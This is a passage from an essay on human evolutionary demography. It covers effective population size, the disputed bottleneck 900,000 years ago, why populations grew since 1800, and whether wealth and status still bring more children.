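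Rodríguez-Ramilo, Fernández and colleagues (2015) explain in *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* that inbreeding increases faster when the effective size is smaller. *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits* reports that the annual increase in inbreeding among Canadian Holsteins nearly tripled, from 0.08 per cent in 2000–2010 to 0.23 per cent in 2010–2018. These cattle figures describe the last few generations, whereas the human figure of 16,000 is an average over hundreds of thousands of years, so comparing them does not show that people are 160 times as diverse as Holsteins.

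### Past population sizes from a single genome

A single average can hide large rises and falls in population size. In 2011 Heng Li and Richard Durbin showed how to recover some of these changes from one person's genome. Because chromosomes exchange pieces over the generations, different stretches of a person's two genome copies have common ancestors of different ages. The more the two copies of a stretch differ, the older their common ancestor. If unusually many common ancestors date from one period, the population was probably small then, because two lines of descent are more likely to meet in a small population.

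In *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences* (2011), Li and Durbin applied this method to people of European, East Asian and West African descent. The effective size of the European and East Asian populations fell from 13,500 about 150,000 years ago to 1,200 between 40,000 and 20,000 years ago. That of the Yoruba of West Africa fell less, from 16,100 to 5,700. Li and Durbin used the older, faster mutation rate. Halving it doubles the sizes and the dates but doesn't change the shape of the history. The method has little power for the last 20,000 years because too few exchanges between chromosomes have occurred since then, so it can't detect the growth that followed farming. Later versions reach more recent times by comparing several genomes, according to the review *Not Just Ne Ne-More*.

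The same method, applied to the Khoisan of southern Africa, suggests that effective size is a poor sign of a population's success. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimates that, of the four populations it compared, the Khoisan have had the largest effective size for about 120,000 years, and that it never fell below 74 per cent of its peak. The effective sizes of the European and Asian populations fell to 8 or 9 per cent of their peaks. Yet there are now billions of people of European and Asian descent, and relatively few Khoisan.

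A rise in effective size also doesn't always mean that there were more people. For any history of rising and falling numbers in one well-mixed population, there is another in which groups of constant size separate and rejoin, and pairs of gene copies reach a common ancestor at exactly the same rate. To tell the two apart, Cousins and colleagues also used how the age of the common ancestor changes along the genome. Their best model has two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing about 80 and 20 per cent of modern ancestry. Such a merger increases diversity even without additional births.

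### The disputed collapse 900,000 years ago

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu and colleagues reported that human ancestors had come close to extinction. They used a new method, FitCoal, to analyse the genomes of 3,154 living people and inferred that only about 1,280 breeding individuals remained between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. If so, the population shrank by about 98.7 per cent and stayed small for 117,000 years. Assuming generations of 24 years, it would have lost about 85 per cent of its initial genetic diversity in that time.

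An earlier paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, had estimated that the effective size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. In about a fifth of the genes studied, the common ancestor was more than 2 million years old, compared with the 2 per cent expected for a sample of 60 gene copies from a population that had always numbered 10,000. This tenfold reduction was lasting, but much milder than the collapse that Hu's team proposed.

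FitCoal works from the site frequency spectrum, a table of how many variants occur once in a sample, how many twice, and so on. The spectrum leaves out much of the information in a genome, and different population histories can produce nearly the same one. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) used another program, mushi, to find a history with only a mild decline that gave almost the same spectrum as the collapse. They then gave FitCoal the spectrum expected from the mild history. FitCoal wrongly inferred a sharp collapse, while two other methods, working from simulated genomes, roughly recovered the mild history.

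Deng's team also found it odd that Hu and colleagues had detected the collapse in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans belonged to the same population 900,000 years ago, so a real collapse should have left traces in both groups. A second reanalysis, *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025), found that a history with the collapse fits the data worse than one without it.

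Some doubts also came from archaeology. Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer, quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, thought humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time. They inferred that whatever caused the collapse either had limited effects on other human lineages or was short-lived.

The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched that average in 194 of the spectrum's 215 categories, while mushi was much less accurate. When the team simulated genomes with a collapse in their past, FitCoal detected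 it and mushi did not. The team also reported no significant difference between the collapses inferred for African and non-African populations, and pointed to a gap in the African fossil record at about the time of the inferred collapse.

This answers some of the criticism. If mushi calculates spectra badly, the mild history may resemble the collapse less closely than Deng's team thought, and if the new result is right, the African puzzle disappears. But Deng's test concerned whether FitCoal reports collapses that never happened, not whether it detects real ones. A more useful test would run FitCoal on many histories without a collapse and count how often it reports one.

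The geneticist Aylwyn Scally told IFLScience, in Taub's *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?* (2024), that a team whose method alone detects a signal has to explain why other methods miss it. They may miss it partly because some of them blur sudden changes. Li and Durbin found that their method spread an abrupt fall over tens of thousands of years. But the case for the collapse depends heavily on one method that is suspected of tending to produce this result, so the sceptics have the better argument for now. Scally and his co-authors also infer a severe bottleneck, but in only one of their two ancestral populations, soon after the split 1.5 million years ago.

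If the collapse was real, it is not a sign of weak motives, just as the blue whale's decline was not. Those 1,280 survivors would have been far scarcer than chimpanzees are today, and close to the score of zero that Cannell counts as failure, yet everyone alive today would be descended from them.

### What growth added

Recent population growth has added a vast number of rare variants to human genomes. At 1.25 mutations per 100 million positions, a baby with two genome copies of about 3 billion positions each has roughly 75 new mutations. The 8.2 billion people now alive therefore have about 600 billion new mutations between them. Only about 9 billion different single-letter changes to the human genome are possible, since each position can change to any of three other letters. Each possible change that doesn't prevent a birth should therefore have arisen about 70 times, on average, among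 people alive today.

Nearly all of these variants are too rare to affect π. Two copies of a gene chosen at random will differ at a given site half the time if half of all copies carry the variant, but only about twice in a million comparisons if one copy in a million carries it. A species can therefore have a huge number of variants even though any two of its members are genetically very similar.

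Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, looked for this effect by measuring the proportion of a newly sequenced person's variants that were absent from a large existing sample. The proportion was significantly higher than models without recent growth predict, and adding growth to the models greatly improved the fit. French Canadians show a similar effect on a smaller scale. They descend from a small group of settlers who arrived fewer than 20 generations ago and whose descendants multiplied rapidly. *Whole-Exome Sequencing Reveals a Rapid Change* found that they have less overall diversity than people in France but an excess of rare variants, a larger proportion of which probably damage genes. Rapid growth had not restored the diversity lost when the colony was founded.

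Selection can also act on smaller differences in a larger population. Chance tends to outweigh selection when an allele's advantage or disadvantage is smaller than about 1/(2Nₑ). With an effective size of 16,000, that threshold is 0.003 per cent, or three extra offspring per 100,000. Prado-Martinez and colleagues found, as expected, that selection had acted more efficiently in ape populations with larger effective sizes. If humans remained as numerous as they are now, selection could eventually act on far smaller differences. This would take a very long time, because even an advantage of 0.003 per cent takes over 30,000 generations to triple the ratio of carriers to non-carriers.

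Population growth affects strongly beneficial mutations sooner, because they arise more often in a large population. In a population of 10,000, a particular single-letter change arises about once in 12,000 generations. Among 8.2 billion people, it arises about 70 times per generation. If it gives a 5 per cent advantage, about one new copy in ten escapes early loss, by Haldane's calculation, so several should succeed in every generation. Each would still take about 480 generations, or 13,000 years, to spread from one copy to half of a population as large as today's.

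### The age of human motives

Effective size is a poor measure of a species' success. It mostly describes the distant past, and it can rise when two populations merge or stay high while a species is dying out. It would therefore be a mistake to cite it for or against Cannell, even though humans rank below central chimpanzees on it.

An effective population size of 16,000 implies that two human copies of a gene have a common ancestor about 860,000 years ago, on average. The common variants people carry today therefore mostly come from ancestors who lived long before farming, in populations that left no more diversity than many ape populations. Life in a population of billions did not shape the hunger, sexual desire and care for infants that people share.

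Selection has had some time to act since farming began. In the 370 generations since, an allele with a 1 per cent advantage could have risen from 1 per cent of the population to 29 per cent, so some inherited differences in what people want may well have changed. In the six and a half generations since 1850, however, the same allele would have risen only from 1 per cent to 1.07 per cent. Even if carriers of a mutation that first appeared in 1850 had left twice as many children as other people in every generation, only about 600 of the 16 billion copies of the gene would now have the mutation.

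This helps Cannell in one respect, because it makes the period since 1850 a test of old motives in a new environment. People met factories and cities with motives that had evolved under very different conditions, and their numbers still rose nearly sevenfold. That growth would have been unsurprising if selection had been adjusting their motives to suit modern life all along. But people had much the same motives for hundreds of thousands of years while their population stayed small. A change in motives therefore cannot explain most of the growth, and the explanation has to include changes in their circumstances, such as food supply and child mortality.

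## Whether growth came from more births or fewer deaths

Cannell takes the growth in human numbers as a sign that evolved motives still serve reproduction. How well the growth supports this view depends partly on whether birth rates rose or death rates fell. A population with 40 births and 39 deaths a year for every 1,000 people takes about 700 years to double. If deaths fall to 15 while births stay at 40, it doubles every 28 years, even though people are having children no faster than before.

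### The net reproduction rate

Demographers combine births and deaths in the net reproduction rate, the average number of daughters a newborn girl will bear, allowing for the chance that she dies first. It is close to the average absolute fitness of the species, counted in females. Above one, the population grows in the long run, and below one it shrinks. A good approximation is:

net reproduction rate ≈ (children per woman / 2.05) × share of girls who survive to childbearing age

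The divisor is 2.05 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Women with five children therefore have 2.44 daughters on average. If 41 per cent of girls survive to childbearing age, the rate is 2.44 × 0.41 = 1.0. If 93 per cent survive, it is 2.3, so each generation is more than twice as large as the one before.

| Children per woman | Girls who survive to childbearing age | Net reproduction rate |
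|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 11.3 | 41% | 2.3 |
| 2.2 | 93% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.7 |

Fewer deaths alone can therefore produce a boom. To get the same growth from births alone, women would need to have more than 11 children each, more than the average in almost any population on record. If the population had grown 2.3-fold in every generation since 1850, it would have multiplied about 200 times. It grew nearly sevenfold instead, because survival improved gradually and women began having fewer children.

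### The forager population paradox

Hunter-gatherers can multiply quickly even without modern medicine. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) compares birth and death rates in ten small-scale populations, five of them hunter-gatherers. Those five averaged 6.2 births per woman and grew by about 1.1 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. The paradox is that only a few million people were alive shortly before farming, after almost 300,000 years of our species.

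Gurven and Davison calculated what would bring growth down to zero. Growth would stop if women in the average of the ten populations had 3.8 children instead of 6.0, but only seven of 75 small-scale societies that do not deliberately limit births average fewer than four. It would also stop if life expectancy fell from 35 years to 21, lower than in any human population on record. Random variation between good and bad years could stop growth only if it were dozens of times larger than the differences between the populations. Disasters that multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have to strike every 12 years, and the Hadza and the Ache, two of the ten groups, have no memory or record of anything like that in about a century.

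They therefore favour a combination. If hunter-gatherers had five births instead of six and death rates 20 per cent higher, a disaster of the same severity every 120 years would hold growth at zero. Each would kill roughly 30 per cent of the population, about the same share as died in epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in Amazonia. The evidence for such disasters is mostly indirect, because they are inferred from the number of deaths needed to stop growth. A real disaster could also affect neighbouring groups very differently. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe* reports that after a huge eruption in southern Japan about 7,300 years ago, populations fell in southern and central Kyushu but grew in the island's north-west, possibly because survivors moved there.

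Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, also suggest that hunter-gatherers multiplied in short bursts until they reached the limit of what their surroundings could feed. Their evidence is tax records from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries for the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, many of whom then lived by hunting and gathering. Numbers rose by 1 to 3 per cent a year in some periods and then fell sharply. War explains a fall in some communities after 1577. The worst crash, between 1645 and 1655, came after rapid growth, and Sámi communities complained of hunger and scarce game. Archaeologists track ancient populations by counting radiocarbon dates, which are too imprecise to show swings lasting 50 to 100 years, so a prehistoric population that looks flat may have risen and fallen many times.

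The two explanations overlap, because overhunting can cause a famine. Gurven and Davison's model has no limit on food, which is a reason to prefer Tallavaara and Jørgensen's account for places where game ran short. In both accounts, people could multiply quickly long before farming, but recurrent deaths kept their numbers down. The modern boom did not require a stronger desire for children than foragers had.

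A comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that human growth came from better survival. A female chimpanzee who lived through all her childbearing years would have about 7.3 births, compared with 6.0 for a woman in the ten human populations. But far fewer chimpanzees live that long, and three of the five groups that Gurven and Davison studied were shrinking. The human advantage was in adult survival, which Gurven and Davison connect with food sharing, cooperation between generations and accumulated knowledge.

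### More births and more deaths with farming

Births probably rose when people took up farming. In *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, Bocquet-Appel (2008) inferred this from skeletons in 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere. Where women have many children, young people make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead. Among people who died after the age of five, the share who died before 20 rose from about 20 to 30 per cent during the first 1,000 years of farming. He estimated that births per woman rose from 5.2 to 7.2.

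Bocquet-Appel attributes the increase to mothers' energy. Farming women ate more cereals and pulses and spent less energy carrying children over long distances, so they could conceive again sooner after a birth. If anything, custom worked against larger families. In a sample of 201 societies, 45 per cent of settled farming peoples abstained from sex for at least a year after a birth, compared with 25 per cent of mobile foragers. If he is right, a change in diet and work raised the birth rate, whether or not anyone wanted more children.

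The increase in births cannot have lasted without more deaths. He estimates that before farming about 39 per cent of girls survived to childbearing age. At that rate, 7.2 births per woman would multiply a population about 170,000 times in 1,000 years. He infers that deaths soon rose almost as fast as births, as villagers drank contaminated water, caught diseases from livestock and breastfed their babies less. Only 28.5 per cent of girls would then have reached childbearing age, and the net reproduction rate would have returned to about one.

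The cemeteries do not show the rise in deaths directly. The estimated rise also implies a life expectancy of about 18 years, lower than any that Gurven and Davison accept for a real human population, so its direction is more credible than its size. The Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, provide a living comparison because some of their camps are mobile and others have settled. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers*, found that settled Agta had more infections and lost more children, but had greater reproductive success overall because they had more births. *Demography of grandmothering* gives 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones.

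The pattern is less clear across many societies. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, studied 10,250 women in 27 societies. Societies classed as farming did not have higher fertility than others, but individual women who farmed more tended to have more children, though not in every society. This fits an effect on women's bodies better than it fits a simple contrast between two ways of life.

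### Falling deaths since 1800

In 1800, roughly 43 per cent of the world's children died before the age of five. The figure was still above 20 per cent in 1950 but is now below 4 per cent. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) estimates when death rates and birth rates began their long fall in each country. Populations usually grew quickly after death rates began to fall but before birth rates did. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and has since dropped below 1 per cent.

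Great Britain is a typical early case. Its death rate began to fall in 1793, but its birth rate did not begin a sustained fall until 1884. Its population grew about three and a half times during the nineteenth century. In Ethiopia, the death rate began to fall in about 1918, a date estimated by projecting back from later data, and the birth rate began to fall in 1994.

Births fell much earlier in France. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, used millions of entries in online family trees to date the start of the decline to about 1760. France was then poor and mostly rural, and about half of its children died before age five. Couples had no modern contraceptives but could use withdrawal. Blanc attributes the change to the Catholic Church's loss of influence, which he measured by how many priests refused an oath to the revolutionary state in 1791.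 He found that births fell earlier where fewer priests had refused. Since the oath came three decades after the decline began, it is only an indirect measure of earlier belief. The French population grew by only about 40 per cent in the nineteenth century.

In France, people cut births long before their children were safe from early death. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield concluded that higher fertility, mainly due to earlier marriage, caused most of the acceleration in England's population growth before about 1820. But higher fertility cannot explain world growth since 1850, because births per woman fell by more than half over that period. Without better survival, that fall would have made the population shrink, so in that sense fewer deaths account for more than all of the growth.

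### Population momentum

A population can keep growing for decades after its net reproduction rate falls to one, because earlier growth has left it with many young people who have yet to become parents. Demographers call this population momentum. For example, suppose everyone has children at 27 and dies at 81, and each generation has been twice as large as the last, so that there are 400 children, 200 people in their parents' generation and 100 in their grandparents'. If each generation only replaces itself from then on, the population still grows from 700 to 1,200 over the next 54 years.

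| | Under 27 | 27 to 53 | 54 to 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When births fall | 400 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| 27 years later | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 54 years later | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |

The population grows by 71 per cent even though no couple has more children than it needs to replace itself. Because population size responds to changes in fertility with a delay, it can also keep growing after fertility falls below replacement. Population size is therefore a poor guide to how many children people are choosing to have now.

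Longer lives also add people without adding births. If everyone in the example died at 54, the final population would be 800 instead of 1,200. Some of the additional grandparents may help their families raise children, but otherwise their survival doesn't make the next generation larger.

### Why fewer people died

Researchers disagree about how much food, sanitation and medicine each contributed to the fall in deaths. The physician Thomas McKeown concluded that better-fed people had become more resistant to infection, because deaths from tuberculosis in England and Wales had fallen by more than three-quarters before the first effective drug arrived in 1947. The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had reached this conclusion largely by ruling out medicine, and had overlooked local governments' efforts to provide sewers, clean water and better housing.

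Energy made it possible to feed many more people. Burger, Lee and Sear (2024), in *Human Evolutionary Demography*, describe historical work showing that population growth in England was linked to real wages until coal became important to the economy. An economy that relied on crops, wood and animals needed more land to produce more, and coal eased that limit because it came from underground. This helps to explain how the population could grow without people going hungrier, but not why children stopped dying of smallpox or diarrhoea.

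In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancies in the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in each period, but life expectancy at any given income also rose over time. He estimated that between 75 and 90 per cent of the worldwide gain from the 1930s to the 1960s came from factors other than countries' own income growth, such as vaccines, insecticides, antibiotics and public health campaigns. Consistent with this, *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2021) found that death rates began to fall at lower and lower incomes as time went on. The paper also reproduced the timing of countries' transitions with a model in which medical and production techniques spread outwards from Britain. The model's good fit makes the spread of knowledge a plausible explanation, but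 does not show how much was due to medicine and how much to production.

In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936 to filtered and chlorinated water, but Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later studied more cities and found much smaller effects. The evidence that vaccines reduced deaths is stronger. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and in 2024 Andrew Shattock and colleagues used a model to estimate that vaccines had saved about 154 million lives in 50 years and accounted for 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant deaths over that time.

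Preston and Michael Haines found that in the United States around 1900, doctors' children died almost as often as other children, although their parents had money, education and the best medical training of the day. By the 1920s the death rate of doctors' children was about a third below average. Doctors had presumably wanted their children to live just as much in 1900, but germ theory had since changed what they did at home.

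### Technology and the wish to keep children alive

This history can support the view that technology and institutions caused the growth while the drive to reproduce weakened. The same motives led to rapid growth only once people had new knowledge and sources of energy. Many of the people who saved children, such as vaccinators, were strangers to them and added nothing to their own inclusive fitness by doing so. Couples also had fewer children even as they became able to raise more.

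However, fewer births do not by themselves prove a weaker drive. A couple will have 2.05 grown children from either five births with 41 per cent survival or 2.2 births with 93 per cent survival. Parents who always wanted two grown children would therefore have reduced births to about 2.2 as survival improved. This explanation fails for France in the 1760s, where births fell while half of all children still died, and for any country where women now have fewer than two children. In those cases, birth control can still explain the fall without any loss of interest in sex.

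On another view, the population boom is evidence that evolved motives still work. The desires to survive and to keep one's children alive are also evolved proxies for fitness, and people who boil water, pay a doctor or have a baby vaccinated are acting on them with better tools. Knowledge of germs would have saved few children if parents had not cared whether they lived. This supports Cannell, because parental care kept raising fitness in environments no ancestor had known.

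These desires also lead people to do things that have little to do with fitness, such as replacing an eighty-year-old's hip or paying for a dog's surgery. Caring for existing children is also a different motive from wanting another child. The second view is right that people's desires were a necessary cause of the growth, but the main changes were in their knowledge and resources. Population growth is therefore good evidence about the proxies concerned with survival and much weaker evidence about the rest. Burger and colleagues note that little is known about how actual fitness changed during the demographic transition, so their field has little direct evidence to add.

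Once few children die, population growth depends mainly on births. Where 93 per cent of girls already reach childbearing age, saving the rest would raise the net reproduction rate by only about 7.5 per cent, and only once. If technology produced the boom while the drive to reproduce weakened, there is no reason for births to settle at replacement, and the population could fall for a long time. If human motives as a whole still track fitness, parents with more wealth and safer children should eventually have enough children to keep the population steady or growing.

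A more modest version of the second view predicts only that parents will keep protecting the children they have, however few. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner report that fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago, which fits the modest version better than the ambitious one. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 27 per cent smaller than the last, even if every girl survived.

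## Whether wealth, status and sex still bring more children

Better food and medicine can enlarge a population whatever its members want, so comparing people within one population tests human motives more directly. If status, wealth and sex are still good proxies for fitness, people who get more of them should leave more descendants. The anthropologist William Irons argued in 1979 that this should hold in most societies, because people admire the achievements that make reproductive success likely.

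Comparing people who live under the same conditions excludes the effects of anything that raises everyone's survival equally. If the wealthier people had more children, that would suggest that wealth is still a proxy for fitness. If they had the same number or fewer, that would suggest that it isn't. Neither result is conclusive. As Symons warned, a third factor can produce a positive correlation, for example if healthy people both earn more and have more children. Having children can also change a parent's income. And because the comparison measures relative fitness, the correlation can stay positive while the whole population shrinks.

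### Men's status in non-industrial societies

In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies to limit the influence of contraception and modern medicine. They measured status by physical size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproduction ranged from the number of wives to the number of surviving children.

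The overall correlation between men's status and reproduction was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.036, so status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the differences in men's reproduction. If both quantities followed a bell curve, a man in the upper half for status would be in the upper half for reproduction about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For dominance rank and mating success among males of other primate species, von Rueden and Jaeggi report 0.80 on a scale that stretches high correlations, which converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. By the same calculation, a male in the upper half for rank would be in the upper half for mating about 73 per cent of the time.

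The correlation between status and reproduction was 0.18 among both hunter-gatherers and farmers, although many hunter-gatherers are much more egalitarian. Marriage customs made more difference. In polygynous societies, where some men had several wives, the correlation between status and surviving children was 0.30, compared with 0.19 in monogamous societies. Status was much more strongly correlated with how many children a man fathered than with whether they survived. Its correlation with child survival was only 0.08 in polygynous societies and close to zero in monogamous ones.

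These results are averages over very different places. Among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, warriors had more surviving children than other men, but among the Waorani, who live in a similar way, they did not. Physical strength is also an awkward measure of status, because a strong man may simply be healthier. Even a weak link is enough for selection to act on over thousands of generations, though, and the results fit the idea that a desire for status evolved partly because it helped men to reproduce. The results cover only men, because few of these studies measured women's status.

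Wealth brought more children in some larger societies too. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After the Industrial Revolution, higher income became associated with fewer children instead of more in much of the world. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called the conflict between social and reproductive success the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

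### Sex without conception

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, surveyed a representative sample of men in Quebec and found no correlation between their status and how many children they had. He then used how often they had sex to estimate how many pregnancies they would have caused without contraception. Status accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in this estimate (a correlation of 0.79).

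With contraception, a man can have more sexual partners but almost no more children. Suppose each act of sex has a 3 per cent chance of causing a pregnancy. A man who has sex 100 times in a year with one woman has a 95 per cent chance of making her pregnant. If he instead has sex 50 times each with two women, each has a 78 per cent chance of becoming pregnant, so he can expect 1.56 pregnancies. If the women use a contraceptive that prevents 99 per cent of conceptions, he can expect about 0.03 pregnancies in either case, so the second partner adds almost nothing, compared with about 0.6 of a pregnancy without contraception.

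Pérusse also blamed monogamy, since a man with one wife cannot have more children than she bears, whatever his status. He concluded that evolutionary explanations remain relevant in modern societies because men's status still affects their sex lives much as it did before. This is a reasonable claim about how the motive works, and Tooby and Cosmides would predict it, because the desire for sex responds to its usual cues whether or not conception can follow. But it does not support the claim that the motive still serves reproduction, since the men who had more sex did not have more children.

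The 62 per cent figure needs some caution. It is the highest Pérusse reports, it relies on men's accounts of their own sex lives, and nobody knows how these men would have behaved if sex had carried a high risk of pregnancy. Later researchers often follow the same approach. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that studies in industrial populations tend to count sexual partners instead of children, assuming that partners led to children in the ancestral past. Such studies can test ideas about what men evolved to want, but not whether getting it still raises fitness.

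### Income and parenthood in rich countries

Pérusse found no link between status and children, but newer data from tax records often show one. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used registers for everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970 who had neither emigrated nor died early. He added up each person's income from age 20 to as late as 60, because income from a single year can mislead: a mother on leave may look poor, and a future surgeon may still be a student.

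Men with the lowest incomes averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and men with higher incomes averaged well over 2. The average kept rising to the top of the income distribution, where it reached nearly 2.5 in the later cohorts. The pattern for women changed over time. Among women born in 1940, those with little income of their own, many of them homemakers, had the most children. Among women born in 1960, those with the lowest incomes had the fewest, and the average peaked somewhat above the middle of the income range.

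Part of the change among women depends on how one counts income. Kolk's main measure includes child allowances and parental leave pay, which the Swedish state pays mostly to mothers. When he counted only earnings from work, the positive link between income and number of children was much weaker for women but about the same for men. Still, women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more from work than childless women, despite spending more than two years on average out of the labour market.

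Most of the pattern comes from childlessness. Childless men and women had the lowest lifetime incomes, while people with two to four children had the highest. Even if fathers at every income have the same average number of children, differences in childlessness can produce a large gap between rich and poor men. For example, if fathers average 2.2 children, but 30 per cent of poor men and 12 per cent of rich men have none, poor men average 1.54 children and rich men 1.94.

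In the Netherlands, too, income matters mainly for the first child. Van Wijk (2024), in *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility*, linked the incomes of everyone of childbearing age to births two years later. The table gives the yearly chance of having a child for people in the top fifth of incomes, divided by the chance for people in the bottom fifth.

| | Men, 2008 | Men, 2022 | Women, 2008 | Women, 2022 |
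|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any birth | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| First birth | 2.38 | 3.11 | 1.63 | 2.44 |

The link was small for second births and almost absent for third and later ones. Van Wijk measured births year by year, so some of the gap may arise because poorer people have their first child later, rather than because they end up with fewer children. He allowed for age, education, employment and migration background, but other differences between rich and poor could still contribute to the gap.

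Italy helps test whether these results depend on generous support for working parents, because it offers less support and has more traditional expectations of mothers. *Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) followed taxpayers in Tuscany from 2003 to 2022. Higher income made a first birth more likely for both men and women. Among nearly 162,000 married couples, those with two high earners were the most likely to become parents and those with two low earners the least. The economist Gary Becker's theory predicts that higher income makes a first birth less likely for women, because a high earner gives up more pay when she stays at home with a child. Couples with two good incomes may be able to pay for childcare instead.

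Max Planck Society's *Too Many Men, Too Few Women* reports that childlessness in Finland is more common among less educated men, and the demographer Henrik-Alexander Schubert suggests that they may struggle to attract partners without a secure income. Personality also matters. Sweden used to assess young men's social maturity at conscription, and *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* found that the men with the lowest scores later had 0.20 fewer children than men with a score of 3. The gap fell to 0.09 once the analysis included income and education. So some of the link between income and children probably reflects traits that help men both at work and in finding a partner.

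Education is related to having children differently from income, especially for women. In Estonia, women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period covered by *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*. Their average peaked at 2.8 among those born in 1959. Women with tertiary education averaged 1.23 in the 1923 cohort and later reached only 1.75. In Japan, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, men with degrees were more likely than other men to have children in all but the oldest cohort studied. Women with degrees were less likely than other women to have children if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but the difference was no longer clear among those born in 1971–1975. In Finland, childlessness has risen at most ages since 1987, and *Childlessness trends at different ages by educational attainment for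 men and women* (Jalovaara and Miettinen, 2025) confirms that less educated men are still more often childless at 40 and 45.

### Whether small families pay off later

Having fewer children might still increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six. If those children become richer and therefore have more children themselves, the smaller family could eventually leave more descendants. Several mathematical models predict this, but testing it requires records that cover multiple generations.

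In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) traced the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They also knew how many children these people's parents had. They followed the descendants to 2009, by which time almost all of the cohort's grandchildren and many of its great-grandchildren had been born.

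Small families did bring social success. Members of the cohort whose parents had one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and adult family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university, especially if their parents were already well off. Weaker advantages lasted into the next two generations, but these more successful descendants did not have more children. Children from the largest families were more likely to die young, yet on average they had slightly higher long-term fitness than those from the smallest.

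To estimate that fitness, the researchers calculated how many more children each living descendant of a cohort member could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They then multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. For example, a grandchild expected to have one more child adds 0.25, and a great-grandchild expected to have 1.6 more adds 0.2.

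Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, across the whole range. If having fewer children led to more descendants, fitness should have peaked at some moderate number. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, but some correlation is inevitable because every grandchild has to come through a child, so the lack of a peak is stronger evidence. The cohort's children had an average of 1.8 children each. At that rate, a person with four children would have 7.2 grandchildren. To match that, someone with two would need each of them to have 3.6 children, a larger advantage than money or schooling could plausibly give in modern Sweden.

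The children of high-status parents, particularly the sons, had more children than those of poorer parents, mainly because fewer sons stayed childless. This advantage disappeared in the next generation. By 2009, high-status families had fewer descendants in the generation after that, but this was because they had children later and had not yet finished having them.

In 1999 James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed that high-status families might have fewer children in ordinary times but survive rare disasters better. The Uppsala records can't be used to test this idea, because Sweden had no famine and no war on its own soil between 1915 and 2009. But Goodman and colleagues have good evidence that smaller families have fewer descendants in ordinary modern conditions.

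The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to balance these against having more children, because wealth and status used to improve children's chances of surviving and reproducing. Now nearly all children survive, but parents can spend almost without limit on helping them compete. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children no longer work to help support themselves, fewer relatives help to raise them, and education takes longer. On this account, parents want their children to succeed as much as ever, but this now leads them to have fewer children.

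### How closely the proxies still track reproduction

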